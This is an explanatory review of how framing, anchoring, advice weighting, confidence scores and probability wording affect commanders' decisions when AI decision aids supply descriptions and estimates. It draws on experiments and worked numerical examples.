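The results are less consistent when the description comes from an AI system. In *Designing Human-AI Systems* (Sánchez Olszewski, 2024), 750 British and American participants played recruiters and decided whether to interview students. An AI tool gave them advice in positive, negative or neutral wording, and the wording had no significant effect on their decisions. But participants also saw each candidate's grades and work experience, so they had more than the tool's wording to judge by. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases during Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath) examined more complicated decisions and found that framing did affect how people worked with an AI helper. A commander's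 choice is closer to these more complicated decisions, though neither experiment involved danger to anyone.

A description can also make a risky plan look certain. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiments, people chose between a 25 percent chance of winning $30 and a 20 percent chance of winning $45, and 42 percent took the $30 gamble. Another group considered a two-stage game with a 75 percent chance of elimination at the first stage, which would leave them with nothing. If they got through, they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. The overall odds were the same as for the first group, but 74 percent of this group chose the $30. They apparently ignored the first stage and preferred the $30 because it seemed certain, although they had only a 25 percent chance of getting it.

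Military plans often have stages that depend on earlier ones. "If the bridge is intact, the northern route is certain to succeed" sounds safer than "the northern route has a 25 percent chance of success", but both describe the same plan accurately if the route requires the bridge and the bridge has a 25 percent chance of being intact.

### How well the effect has held up

The original experiment found a real effect but overestimated its size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was 0.60 standard deviations, about half the original 1.13, and was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples. It was similar in the United States and abroad, and in laboratories and online.

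*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also estimates the effect at about 0.60. It cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries in which the effect was 0.61. If people would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.60 is roughly the difference between 36 and 64 percent choosing the sure option. This estimate is more reliable than the averages for nudges because Klein and colleagues included every sample they collected, whatever its result.

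Having seen the problem before doesn't seem to weaken the framing effect. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of one group of online workers remembered the problem, and the effect was no weaker among people with prior exposure. Across that whole group of workers, 73.7 percent chose the sure option when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 41.0 percent chose it when they were described as deaths.

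One large study found almost nothing. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, put the problem to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 as a choice about loosening COVID restrictions in their state. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points and could easily have been chance. (A version that gave both lives saved and deaths made the sure option more popular than either wording alone.)

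There are reasons to doubt that this shows people resist framing when the stakes feel real, though such resistance would be good news for military use. Most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that Gaines collected were at least as large as the one from Klein and colleagues, and some of those studies also asked about COVID. Within the 2020 sample, people who knew someone who had died of the disease showed a gap of about 20 points, compared with 6 for people who didn't. The bereaved group had only 134 people, so this difference is weak evidence against the idea that personal involvement protects people from framing.

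### What "200 saved" leaves out

The psychologist David Mandel argued that the two wordings don't mean the same thing. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The sure option is then better in the first version than in the second, so it is sensible to prefer it only in the first. A commander could easily read a staff estimate this way, since "the trucks can bring out 200" sounds like a minimum.

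Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the ordinary wording, 58 percent chose the sure option in the lives-saved version and 26 percent in the deaths version. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap shrank, but with about 38 people in each group the change was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used "exactly" in classes, and over two years 63 percent of 250 students chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people and 25 percent when it was described as letting 400 die. Some readers may well take the numbers to mean "at least", but this doesn't explain most of the effect.

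A related objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the sure option is described less completely than the gamble. "200 people will be saved" omits the 400 who die, and "400 people will die" omits the 200 who live, whereas the gamble's description covers both of its outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the problem on samples of 906 and 521 people, changing which parts of the outcomes each description included. The usual pattern could grow, vanish or reverse depending on the combination.

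Earlier studies had suggested that the effect appears only when the descriptions are mismatched in this way. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found that some of the effect remains when every option states both the gain and the loss. Leaving out one of them therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the choice of positive or negative words accounts for some of the rest. The omission is the easier part to fix in a decision aid, because completing "The trucks save 200 soldiers" with "and 400 die" takes only three words.

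### Politicians, cadets and officers

Framing also affects political leaders. Sheffer and Loewen (2018) gave a modified disease problem to 440 serving local politicians in the United States and found that the wording changed their stated willingness to take risks (*Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*). Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) ran decision experiments with elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*). They found that politicians were at least as prone to common decision errors as other citizens, and that framing strongly affected their choices about risk.

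Subject expertise offers no obvious protection either. Gaines repeats Kahneman's recollection that Tversky tried the disease problem on public-health officials, who were as susceptible as anyone. When told their answers were inconsistent, they responded with "embarrassed silence". This is an anecdote without figures, but the officials' work involved choices much like the one in the experiment.

The most direct military test is *Words Matter* (Konheim-Kalkstein and Matthew, 2025), which gave 173 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a military scenario with a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a risky option. The cadets chose the risky option more often when the wording stressed losses. It made no difference whether the outcomes concerned people or the mission, so the effect isn't limited to descriptions of human lives. The conference abstract gives the direction of the effect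 but not its size, and cadets have not yet commanded anyone in combat.

In an older study, *Risk, decision frames, and experience*, Hayden and Thomas (1982) surveyed about 300 US Army officers and found them more willing to take risks in combat decisions than in financial ones. They used "decision frame" to mean the setting of the decision, so the result doesn't show a framing effect, in which different descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. Senior officers also tended to accept more risk than junior ones, and Hayden and Thomas suggest that the promotion system may favour risk-takers. If so, a description that encourages boldness would reach senior commanders who are already inclined to take risks.

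### From experiments to wars

Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain why leaders gamble. According to the encyclopedia article *Prospect theory*, Rose McDermott applied the theory to the Suez crisis of 1956, the U-2 spy plane crisis of 1960, the admission of the Shah of Iran to the United States in 1979 and the attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in 1980. In a 2007 essay for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that leaders who are losing a war tend to fight on because they are reluctant to cut their losses.

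Battle records give this argument some support. *Prospect Theory Goes to War* analysed how long twentieth-century battles lasted and found that losses made a side more willing to continue, up to a point. Changes in a side's own position also mattered much more than its position compared with the enemy's, as expected if commanders judge by a reference point in their own recent past. But armies may also suffer heavy losses and keep fighting because the ground is important, and the records can't fully separate that explanation from a psychological one.

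Scholars can choose the reference point after they know what the leader did, a recurring problem in this literature. If President Carter's reference point in April 1980 was the time before militants seized the US embassy, he was facing a loss, and the risky rescue fits prospect theory. If he had come to treat the standoff as normal, he had no loss to recover, and the theory doesn't predict a gamble. A scholar who infers the reference point from the decision can make almost any decision fit. The theory offers little help in identifying the reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available". *Gains and losses in the eyes of the beholder* cites a similar criticism from the political scientist Jack Levy, that prospect theory is not a complete theory of decision-making because it aims to explain which option people choose but not how they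 arrive at the choice.

Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, add that studies of foreign policy typically ignore probability weighting. In the garrison example, the leader prefers a breakout with a 5 percent chance of success whether the outcome is described as a gain or a loss. A scholar who ignored probability weighting might see that choice and wrongly conclude that the leader was facing a loss.

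These criticisms weaken the historical case studies much more than the experiments, where researchers set the wording in advance and assign it at random. A decision aid resembles the experiments in that its baseline is on the screen before the commander decides. Investigators could look up that baseline afterwards if the software keeps records.

The other main difference between experiments and real decisions is that leaders hear from several advisers. Winger (2017), in *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict*, examined the crisis of August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in the demilitarised zone. Winger argues that because civilian and military authorities have different responsibilities, they can see the same crisis from different reference points, and so assess its risks differently and recommend competing policies. A leader who listens to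 both hears more than one frame. This won't necessarily cancel the framing effect, since one adviser may be more persuasive or speak first, but it gives the leader a chance to notice that the description matters. A headquarters could lose that chance if every section took its wording from the same decision aid.

### Military text rewritten by AI

In *Shaping Choices* (2025, *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Annual Meeting*), Jang, Macedo Salas and McLaughlin studied framing together with AI-simplified text. They gave 274 American undergraduates one of two military scenarios. A task force could either strike a militant leader in a building that also housed civilians or neutralise explosives in a village. Half the students read a text full of military jargon, and the other half also got a plain-language version produced by an AI tool. A final assessment gave the operation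 either a 50 percent likelihood of success or a 50 percent likelihood of failure.

Students who read about success rated military action as more desirable than those who read about failure, averaging 6.43 compared with 5.88. Simplifying the text had a somewhat larger effect, with averages of 6.48 for the AI-simplified version and 5.74 for the jargon version. But when the students had to say yes or no to military action, neither the framing nor the simplification made a significant difference.

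Framing may have affected the students' choices as well as their attitudes without the study detecting it. A yes-or-no answer can miss a change in attitude, because a person can become more favorable to an operation and still answer no. With about 137 students per wording, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in their choices. The framing was also mild, because at 50 percent the figures for success and failure are the same and only the word changed. On the other hand, a scenario with one proposed operation tests attribute framing, while the large shifts in the disease problem come from choices between a sure option and a gamble.

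The effect of the simplified text is harder to interpret, because the students who received it read both versions and so spent longer with the scenario. Jang and colleagues also report that these students found the task more demanding, but the workload figures nearly duplicate those for desirability, which suggests a copying error. Comprehension scores differed between the two scenarios, but they report no difference between the jargon and AI versions. The plain-language text thus made military action more appealing without measurably improving the students' comprehension.

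## Anchoring on machine-generated numbers

Military plans come with estimates of friendly casualties, duration and civilian deaths. Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it more than the information it provides justifies. A commander who sees a decision aid's figure of 100 casualties before settling on an estimate may end up closer to 100 than the evidence supports.

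Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974, using a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25 percent, and people who saw 65 estimated 45 percent, as Collins recounts in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025).

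The anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The wheel's number is unrelated to the United Nations, so any index above 0 indicates an error. A decision aid's casualty figure usually contains information, which makes it much harder to tell how much influence is too much.

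### Why a number pulls

Psychologists have three main explanations for anchoring. One, called insufficient adjustment, is that people start at the anchor and move away from it but stop too early, for instance at the first figure that seems plausible. A commander who finds anything from 30 to 70 casualties plausible would then stop at 70 after seeing an estimate of 100, and at 30 after seeing an estimate of 10.

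In the selective accessibility account, a commander who considers whether the true figure could be 100 thinks of reasons why it might be, such as a minefield on the approach. Those reasons then come to mind most easily when the commander makes an estimate.

Scale distortion changes how people use numbers without changing what they believe about a battle. To a commander who has just seen a figure of 1,000, 60 sounds small, so a commander who expects moderate losses writes down a larger number.

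The accounts imply different remedies. More time should help a commander who stops adjusting too early. If the problem is selective accessibility, listing reasons the machine's figure is wrong should help. If the anchor only distorts the scale, the commander still understands the battle correctly, and the harm comes when someone copies the inflated number into a decision matrix or a medical plan.

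The evidence does not clearly favour one account of anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the prediction that people with less time stay closer to the anchor in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. In two of those studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers, anchoring itself disappeared. They also cite a 2019 paper that reports failures to replicate a key result behind selective accessibility.

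*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. Its results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility, but they also fit a "noise" account, in which anchors have more effect on people whose own estimates are less steady. Anchoring was stronger when people had to do something mentally demanding at the same time, as officers in a busy headquarters often do. But Röseler (2024) reports three replications, with 657 people in all, in which neither mental load nor a warning about anchoring made a difference. Anchoring itself still occurred in those replications, so the evidence that it happens is much stronger than the evidence about what strengthens it.

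### How large the effect is

The largest review is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If officers' casualty estimates for an operation have a standard deviation of 20, an effect of that size would make the average estimate about 16 casualties higher after a high anchor than after a low one. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it. In this respect, the evidence for anchoring is much stronger than the evidence for nudges, whose average effect nearly vanished under some corrections.

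Results varied widely between studies. Effects were smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the estimate, or when people only came across it in passing, so the wheel is a poor guide to how strong anchoring usually is. People seem to respond more to numbers that look relevant, and the metastudy also found that less informative anchors had less effect. A casualty forecast in a military briefing looks highly relevant, so it should influence estimates more than a number from a wheel does, though some of that extra influence is a sensible response to information.

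Several features of a briefing that might seem important made little or no difference in the metastudy. One was whether the anchor was a round number or a precise one, so changing "103 casualties" to "about 100" would probably not help. Nor did a page break between the anchor and the estimate, which suggests that moving the machine's figure to an earlier slide would not help either. Rewarding people for accuracy also had little effect, although the meta-analysis had found weaker anchoring in studies that offered rewards. More extreme anchors had larger effects, and people who felt they knew the subject well were less affected. (The two works began as one preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, so where they agree, they are not two independent teams reaching the same conclusion.)

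Whether people see the number before or after the evidence may matter more. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after reading background information. Those who saw it first gave estimates closer to it. On average, their estimates were 51 percent as far from the anchor as the true value was, compared with 68 percent for those who saw it afterwards. Similarly, in the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI summary had more influence when it came before the customer reviews than when it came after them. Commanders might therefore be less anchored by an aid's estimate if they read the intelligence first.

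### Measuring movement towards the machine

The anchoring index needs two groups who see different anchors. The weight of advice needs only one person, who makes an estimate before and after seeing the advice. It is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a commander expects 40 casualties, sees a machine figure of 100 and settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.5. A commander who ignored the machine would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. Nobody can calculate the weight afterwards unless the commander recorded the first estimate.

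The weight cannot be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, because that would mean dividing by zero. When the two are close, a small change produces a large weight. A commander who starts at 40, sees 42 and ends at 44 gets a weight of 2. Researchers often drop such cases or cut the weights off at 0 and 1, which can change the result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment with 69 people in which the average weight on a personal AI's advice was 0.55 when the researchers fitted one equation to all the forecasts. It was 0.41 when they calculated each weight separately, dropped the close cases and cut off the extremes. For advice from a human expert, the two methods gave 0.55 and 0.44. A difference of 0.1 between two published studies may therefore come entirely from how the weights were calculated.

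*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the distance still left to the advice, so it ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a commander distrusts the machine and lowers an estimate from 40 to 20 after seeing its advice of 100. The ordinary weight is −0.33, but this version gives 0.2, as if the machine had slightly persuaded the commander.

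### When moving towards the machine is right

If the machine's figure contains information that the commander lacks, ignoring it is a mistake. How far to move depends on how accurate each estimate is. Suppose that neither tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If the commander gives the machine a weight *w*, the variance of the final estimate's error is:

(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × machine variance

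The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and this expression is smallest when:

*w* = own variance / (own variance + machine variance)

If the commander's errors have a standard deviation of 30 casualties and the machine's have one of 15, the best weight for the machine's estimate is 900 / (900 + 225), or 0.8. If the commander first estimates 40 casualties and the machine estimates 100, the commander should settle on 88. Settling on 70, the midpoint, gives the machine's estimate too little weight. Weighting the two equally produces errors with a standard deviation of 16.8, compared with 15 for copying the machine and 13.4 for using the best weight.

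The same final estimate of 70 can be too low, exactly right or too high:

| Commander's standard deviation | Machine's standard deviation | Best weight on the machine | Best final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 15 | 30 | 0.2 | 52 |

A weight of 0.5 on advice does not prove bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite work that treats 0.5 as the rational weight for independent, well-meant advice, which is right when the adviser and the person advised are equally accurate. They also cite work in which people typically move only about 30 percent of the way toward the advice. A weight above 0.3 therefore shows more influence than usual, but not necessarily too much.

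Independence is hard to assume in a headquarters, where the commander and the aid may both rely on the same drone footage. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the machine rises from 0.8 to 1 in the first row of the table, because the commander's estimate no longer adds anything useful, and falls from 0.2 to 0 in the last row. Shared errors make it more important to know which of the two is more accurate, and less useful to average their estimates.

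A consistent error in the aid's estimates also changes the calculation. A commander who knows that the aid overestimates casualties by 30 can subtract 30 first. If the commander does not know, the best weight in the first row falls to 900 / (900 + 225 + 30²), or about 0.44. A weight of 0.8 would then be too high, but the commander could not tell that from a single briefing.

### When reliance is a bias

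Collins objects to researchers who label any reliance on a machine "anchoring bias". His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers used an AI's predictions to judge whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and arranged the practice questions to match that figure. They then reversed eight of the AI's predictions in the test, which cut its accuracy there to 58 percent. Workers who followed the reversed predictions did badly, but they were relying on what the researchers had told and shown them.

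In a second experiment from the same study, the arrangements that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. Collins thinks people more often give machines too little weight than too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone.

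His argument implies that the online workers were not irrational. But a commander who trusts a vendor's exaggerated accuracy figure may combine the numbers correctly and still reach a bad estimate. Training that commander to resist anchoring would not help, because the error is in the accuracy figure.

Users often have no figure for an AI's accuracy. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that when people do not know how an AI's answers relate to the truth, there is no single correct amount by which they should change their minds. In their experiment, 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and judged the probability that each person was over 21. The participants then received an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their answers.

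People changed their answers more when the AI contradicted a view they held strongly than when they had been unsure. This reverses the usual statistical rule, in which evidence of a given strength moves a near-certain person less than an undecided one. When the AI agreed with a strong view, people hardly changed their answers. The pattern was the same among participants who had learned how accurate the AI was. If commanders behave similarly, those with firm opinions would shift most when a machine disagrees with them. But judging faces carries little risk, and a participant who enters 2 percent on a slider may be much less certain than that.

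Experts can also make the opposite mistake. Kovach and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave AI advice too little weight when reading X-rays. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

Researchers can test whether people are biased by a machine's number or using it sensibly in two ways. They can choose the number at random and tell participants that it is random, or they can collect many real estimates with known outcomes and check whether giving the machine's number more or less weight would have reduced the errors. One commander's shift from 40 to 70 is not enough to show bias by either method.

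### Pathologists with an AI

Rosbach and colleagues' experiment is one of the few in which trained professionals used a working AI on a numerical task from their own job. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half the images in each round.

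The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 percent, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in another 29. Following the AI across the threshold therefore caused slightly more errors than it corrected, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7 percent also understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 estimates include cases in which the AI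 was right or the expert was already wrong.

Time pressure did not change how often this happened, with 19 cases in each condition. But the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, and the AI's weight across all the estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring. It could equally be good judgement, because the experts' own estimates were about 13 percent less accurate when they had to hurry, and people should rely more on a machine when their own estimates get worse. If 0.41 was the right weight without the countdown, the variance formula gives about 0.47 with it, almost exactly what the experts did. (This assumes that the errors are independent and unbiased, and that the AI was equally accurate in both conditions.)

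The weight of 0.44 probably also overstates the AI's influence. No group repeated the task without the AI, and people who look at an image again two weeks later will change some answers anyway. Where the AI was accurate, a careful second look would have moved the experts towards its estimate even if they had never seen it. But they also moved towards its estimate when it was poor, though less far, which is harder to defend.

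More experienced experts relied on the AI less. People relied on it more when they were more confident in their AI-assisted answers, and access to the AI raised their average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A commander's confidence in a final casualty estimate may therefore be poor evidence that the commander reached it independently.

### Threat ratings that rarely go down

The closest military evidence concerns numbers from earlier staff work. Military intelligence analysts normally start from the last assessment of an area and update it. Bang and Liwång (2016), in *Influences on threat assessment in a military context*, found that officers were reluctant to lower an existing threat rating.

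Bang, a Swedish intelligence officer, described an experiment of this kind in his doctoral dissertation. According to the Swedish Defense University's *The intelligence services' assessments are influenced by the organizational culture* (2017), three groups assessed the threat to Swedish units in Afghanistan. One group saw no earlier assessments, and the other two received different amounts of material from them. The group that saw none departed furthest from the earlier ratings. The other two stayed close to those ratings, were reluctant to lower the threat level and mostly recommended raising it.

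Staying close to a colleague's recent assessment can be sensible, because it contains information. The reluctance to lower it is more troubling. If officers raise a rating when the news is bad but do not lower it when the news is good, the rating can only rise. Bang attributes this reluctance to a "better-safe-than-sorry" strategy. Such caution is reasonable when deciding how much armour to wear, but a rating that already includes a safety margin misleads the next analyst, who may add another. A decision aid that uses the last rating could pass on the inflated figure without anyone seeing where it came from.

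Teixeira Weidenholm and Lindquist (2025) found a similar asymmetry in *Hur Tungt Väger Ankaret?*, a Swedish bachelor's thesis. In their experiment, 85 people judged the severity of fictional threats to Sweden's defence, some of which came with an analyst's rating. High ratings influenced their judgments, but low ones had no clear effect. If the same holds for machine estimates, an aid that exaggerates a threat would distort commanders' judgments more than one that plays it down. However, 85 participants are too few to rule out a modest effect of low ratings.

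In *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, Wickens, Ketels and colleagues (2010) studied a related problem in which the anchor is the earliest evidence rather than a number. In their simulation, participants received seven pieces of intelligence about an enemy threat, one after another. They gave too much weight to the early reports, which were less reliable because the enemy could have moved since. In a second experiment, instructions that stressed the age of the information led people to give more weight to the latest reports, but did not eliminate the bias. A decision aid that issues a threat score at dawn and updates it through the day could cause the same problem if the commander remembers the first score best.

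### Machines that anchor too

The machine's number may itself result from something like anchoring. In the thesis *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning*, Last (2026), a US Army captain, gave eight AI models the case file of an American missile programme that was cancelled in 2004. The file contained the programme's own draft estimates of 48 months of development and $108,000 to $120,000 per missile, and an independent estimate of 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile.

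Each of the eight models answered 30 times. Seven chose the programme's schedule and cost every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often chose the independent figures. In Last's count, 219 of the 240 runs (91 percent) showed anchoring, compared with 13 of 31 human acquisition professionals (42 percent). The human figure is approximate because the thesis gives inconsistent percentages for the same choices.

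The programme's figures came first in the case file, but they also appeared more often and had official backing. Last suggests that the models favoured them because more of the material supported them. He did not reverse the order, so the experiment cannot show whether position mattered. Whatever the reason, if an aid reads the staff's draft and repeats its estimate, the commander may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

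### Casualties, force ratios, duration and civilian harm

No published experiment appears to have given serving commanders randomly varied machine estimates of casualties, force ratios, duration or civilian harm and measured how far their own estimates moved. Kodilkar (2025) notes in *Human Biases and Errors Impacting Military Decision Making* that research on biases in military decisions in general is limited compared with civilian research. Gurney and colleagues found that anchoring affected how 400 people worked with an AI helper, but the participants were members of the public turning dials on a screen, and the anchor was a true statement of the best available score, more like a target than a forecast. What follows is therefore inference from other tasks.

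It is hard to know how much weight to give a machine's casualty forecasts, because an army can compare a forecast with the outcome only for the plan it carried out. If an aid overestimates casualties from river crossings, commanders will avoid them and the army will never discover the error.

Armies already use a force ratio as a deliberate anchor, traditionally three attackers to one defender. Against 2,000 defenders, that implies 6,000 troops. If an aid recommends five to one, or 10,000 troops, a commander who gives the two figures equal weight will send 8,000. The extra 2,000 troops must come from elsewhere, which may weaken another sector. The five-to-one ratio is unlikely to distort the commander's casualty estimate directly, because anchors have less effect on estimates made on a different scale.

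Estimates of how long an operation will take are probably the most exposed to the problem Last describes. A plan repeats its timetable in every annex, while evidence about how long similar operations took may fill one paragraph or be missing. An aid that summarises the plan will therefore tend to present the planners' optimistic timetable to the commander as a forecast.

A small shift in an estimate of civilian harm can have a large effect, because rules often depend on a threshold. Suppose a strike needs approval from a higher headquarters if it is likely to kill more than 10 civilians. A commander who expects 14 deaths and sees a machine estimate of 4 might settle on 9, a weight of 0.5, and the strike would no longer need approval. As with the pathologists, an aid could make estimates more accurate on average and still push some of them to the wrong side of the threshold. These errors are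 also harder to learn from than errors about an army's own casualties. Armies know fairly well how many of their own soldiers died, but often cannot establish how many civilians were in a building before it was hit, so they may never find out how much weight the aid's estimate deserved.

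## Confidence scores and probability words

Decision aids often attach a confidence score or label to what they show. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* gives the example of software that ranks targets and shows a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each.

A score of 90 percent beside a suspected missile launcher could be:

- the chance that the vehicle really is a launcher;
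- the chance that a strike would destroy it;
- an internal score that the model uses for sorting, which need not match how often it is right.

The probability that a target has been correctly identified is easy to confuse with the probability that a strike will destroy it. If a vehicle is 90 percent likely to be a launcher and a strike is 80 percent likely to destroy the vehicle, the chance of destroying a launcher is only 72 percent.

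Ordinary users disagree about what confidence scores mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who use chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

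### Calibration

An aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated aid labels 200 vehicles as launchers, each with 90 percent confidence, about 20 of them are something else. If only 70 percent are launchers, 60 are something else, three times as many errors as the stated confidence implies. An army needs a record of many labelled vehicles and what they turned out to be, because a single strike cannot show whether the aid is well calibrated.

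Good calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 70 percent of the vehicles are launchers, an aid that labels every vehicle "70 percent likely to be a launcher" is perfectly calibrated but does not help a commander choose between them. Researchers also measure discrimination, often with a statistic called the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

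The Brier score reflects both qualities. With *p* as the stated probability and *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the average of:

(*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. An aid that always states 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.25. If it stated 70 percent confidence instead, it would score 0.21.

### Cut-offs, colours and overall scores

Labels can influence a commander's choice even when the scores behind them are sound. If the cut-off for "high" confidence is 75 percent, a target scored at 74 percent is labelled "medium" and one at 76 percent "high", or amber and green if the display uses colours. Yet their error rates are almost the same, with 26 errors in 100 targets at 74 percent and 24 in 100 at 76 percent. A target at 99 percent gets the same label as one at 76 percent, although only one in 100 targets at that score would be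 an error. Lowering the cut-off to 70 percent would move the 74 percent target from "medium" to "high" without any new intelligence.

The right cut-off depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If *W* is the harm of striking the wrong vehicle and *M* is the harm of letting a real launcher go, a strike is worthwhile when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong strike is three times as bad as a missed launcher, the cut-off is 75 percent. If it is nine times as bad, perhaps because the vehicle is beside a school, the cut-off is 90 percent. An aid that uses one cut-off for every target applies the same trade-off to all of them, possibly without the commander's approval.

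In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026) describes emerging systems that act automatically once confidence reaches a threshold, and argues that commanders should set strict thresholds and test the algorithms before fighting starts. Testing matters as much as strictness because targets scored at 90 percent will pass a 75 percent threshold even if only 70 percent of them are correct.

An overall score can also hide disagreement between sources. Suppose satellite images suggest a 95 percent chance that a vehicle is a launcher, while intercepted radio traffic suggests 45 percent. A simple average is 70 percent, the same as for a second vehicle that both sources put at 70. A commander who sees only the average cannot distinguish the two cases, yet waiting may be worthwhile only in the first, if an hour of drone surveillance could show which source is right.

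### Kent's words and the American standard

Intelligence officers struggled with vague labels long before AI. In March 1951 an American estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department's planning staff had understood something much lower. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

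Kent and a colleague then drew up a table. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also objected that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word, and Kent agreed with regret. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

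American intelligence analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. The table compares these ranges with the median probabilities respondents assigned to the terms in a 2015 survey, as given in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

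| Official term | Official range | Closest survey phrase | Median reading (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost no chance | 2% (±17) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 5% (±17) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 20% (±15) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About even | 50% (±5) |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 70% (±11) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 90% (±8) |
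| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% (±11) |

The median reader takes "unlikely" to mean 20 percent, the very bottom of the official range. An analyst who sees a 40 percent chance that civilians are in a building can correctly write "unlikely", and a typical reader will think the chance is half that. Readers also disagree most about words for small chances, which a report on civilian harm would often use.

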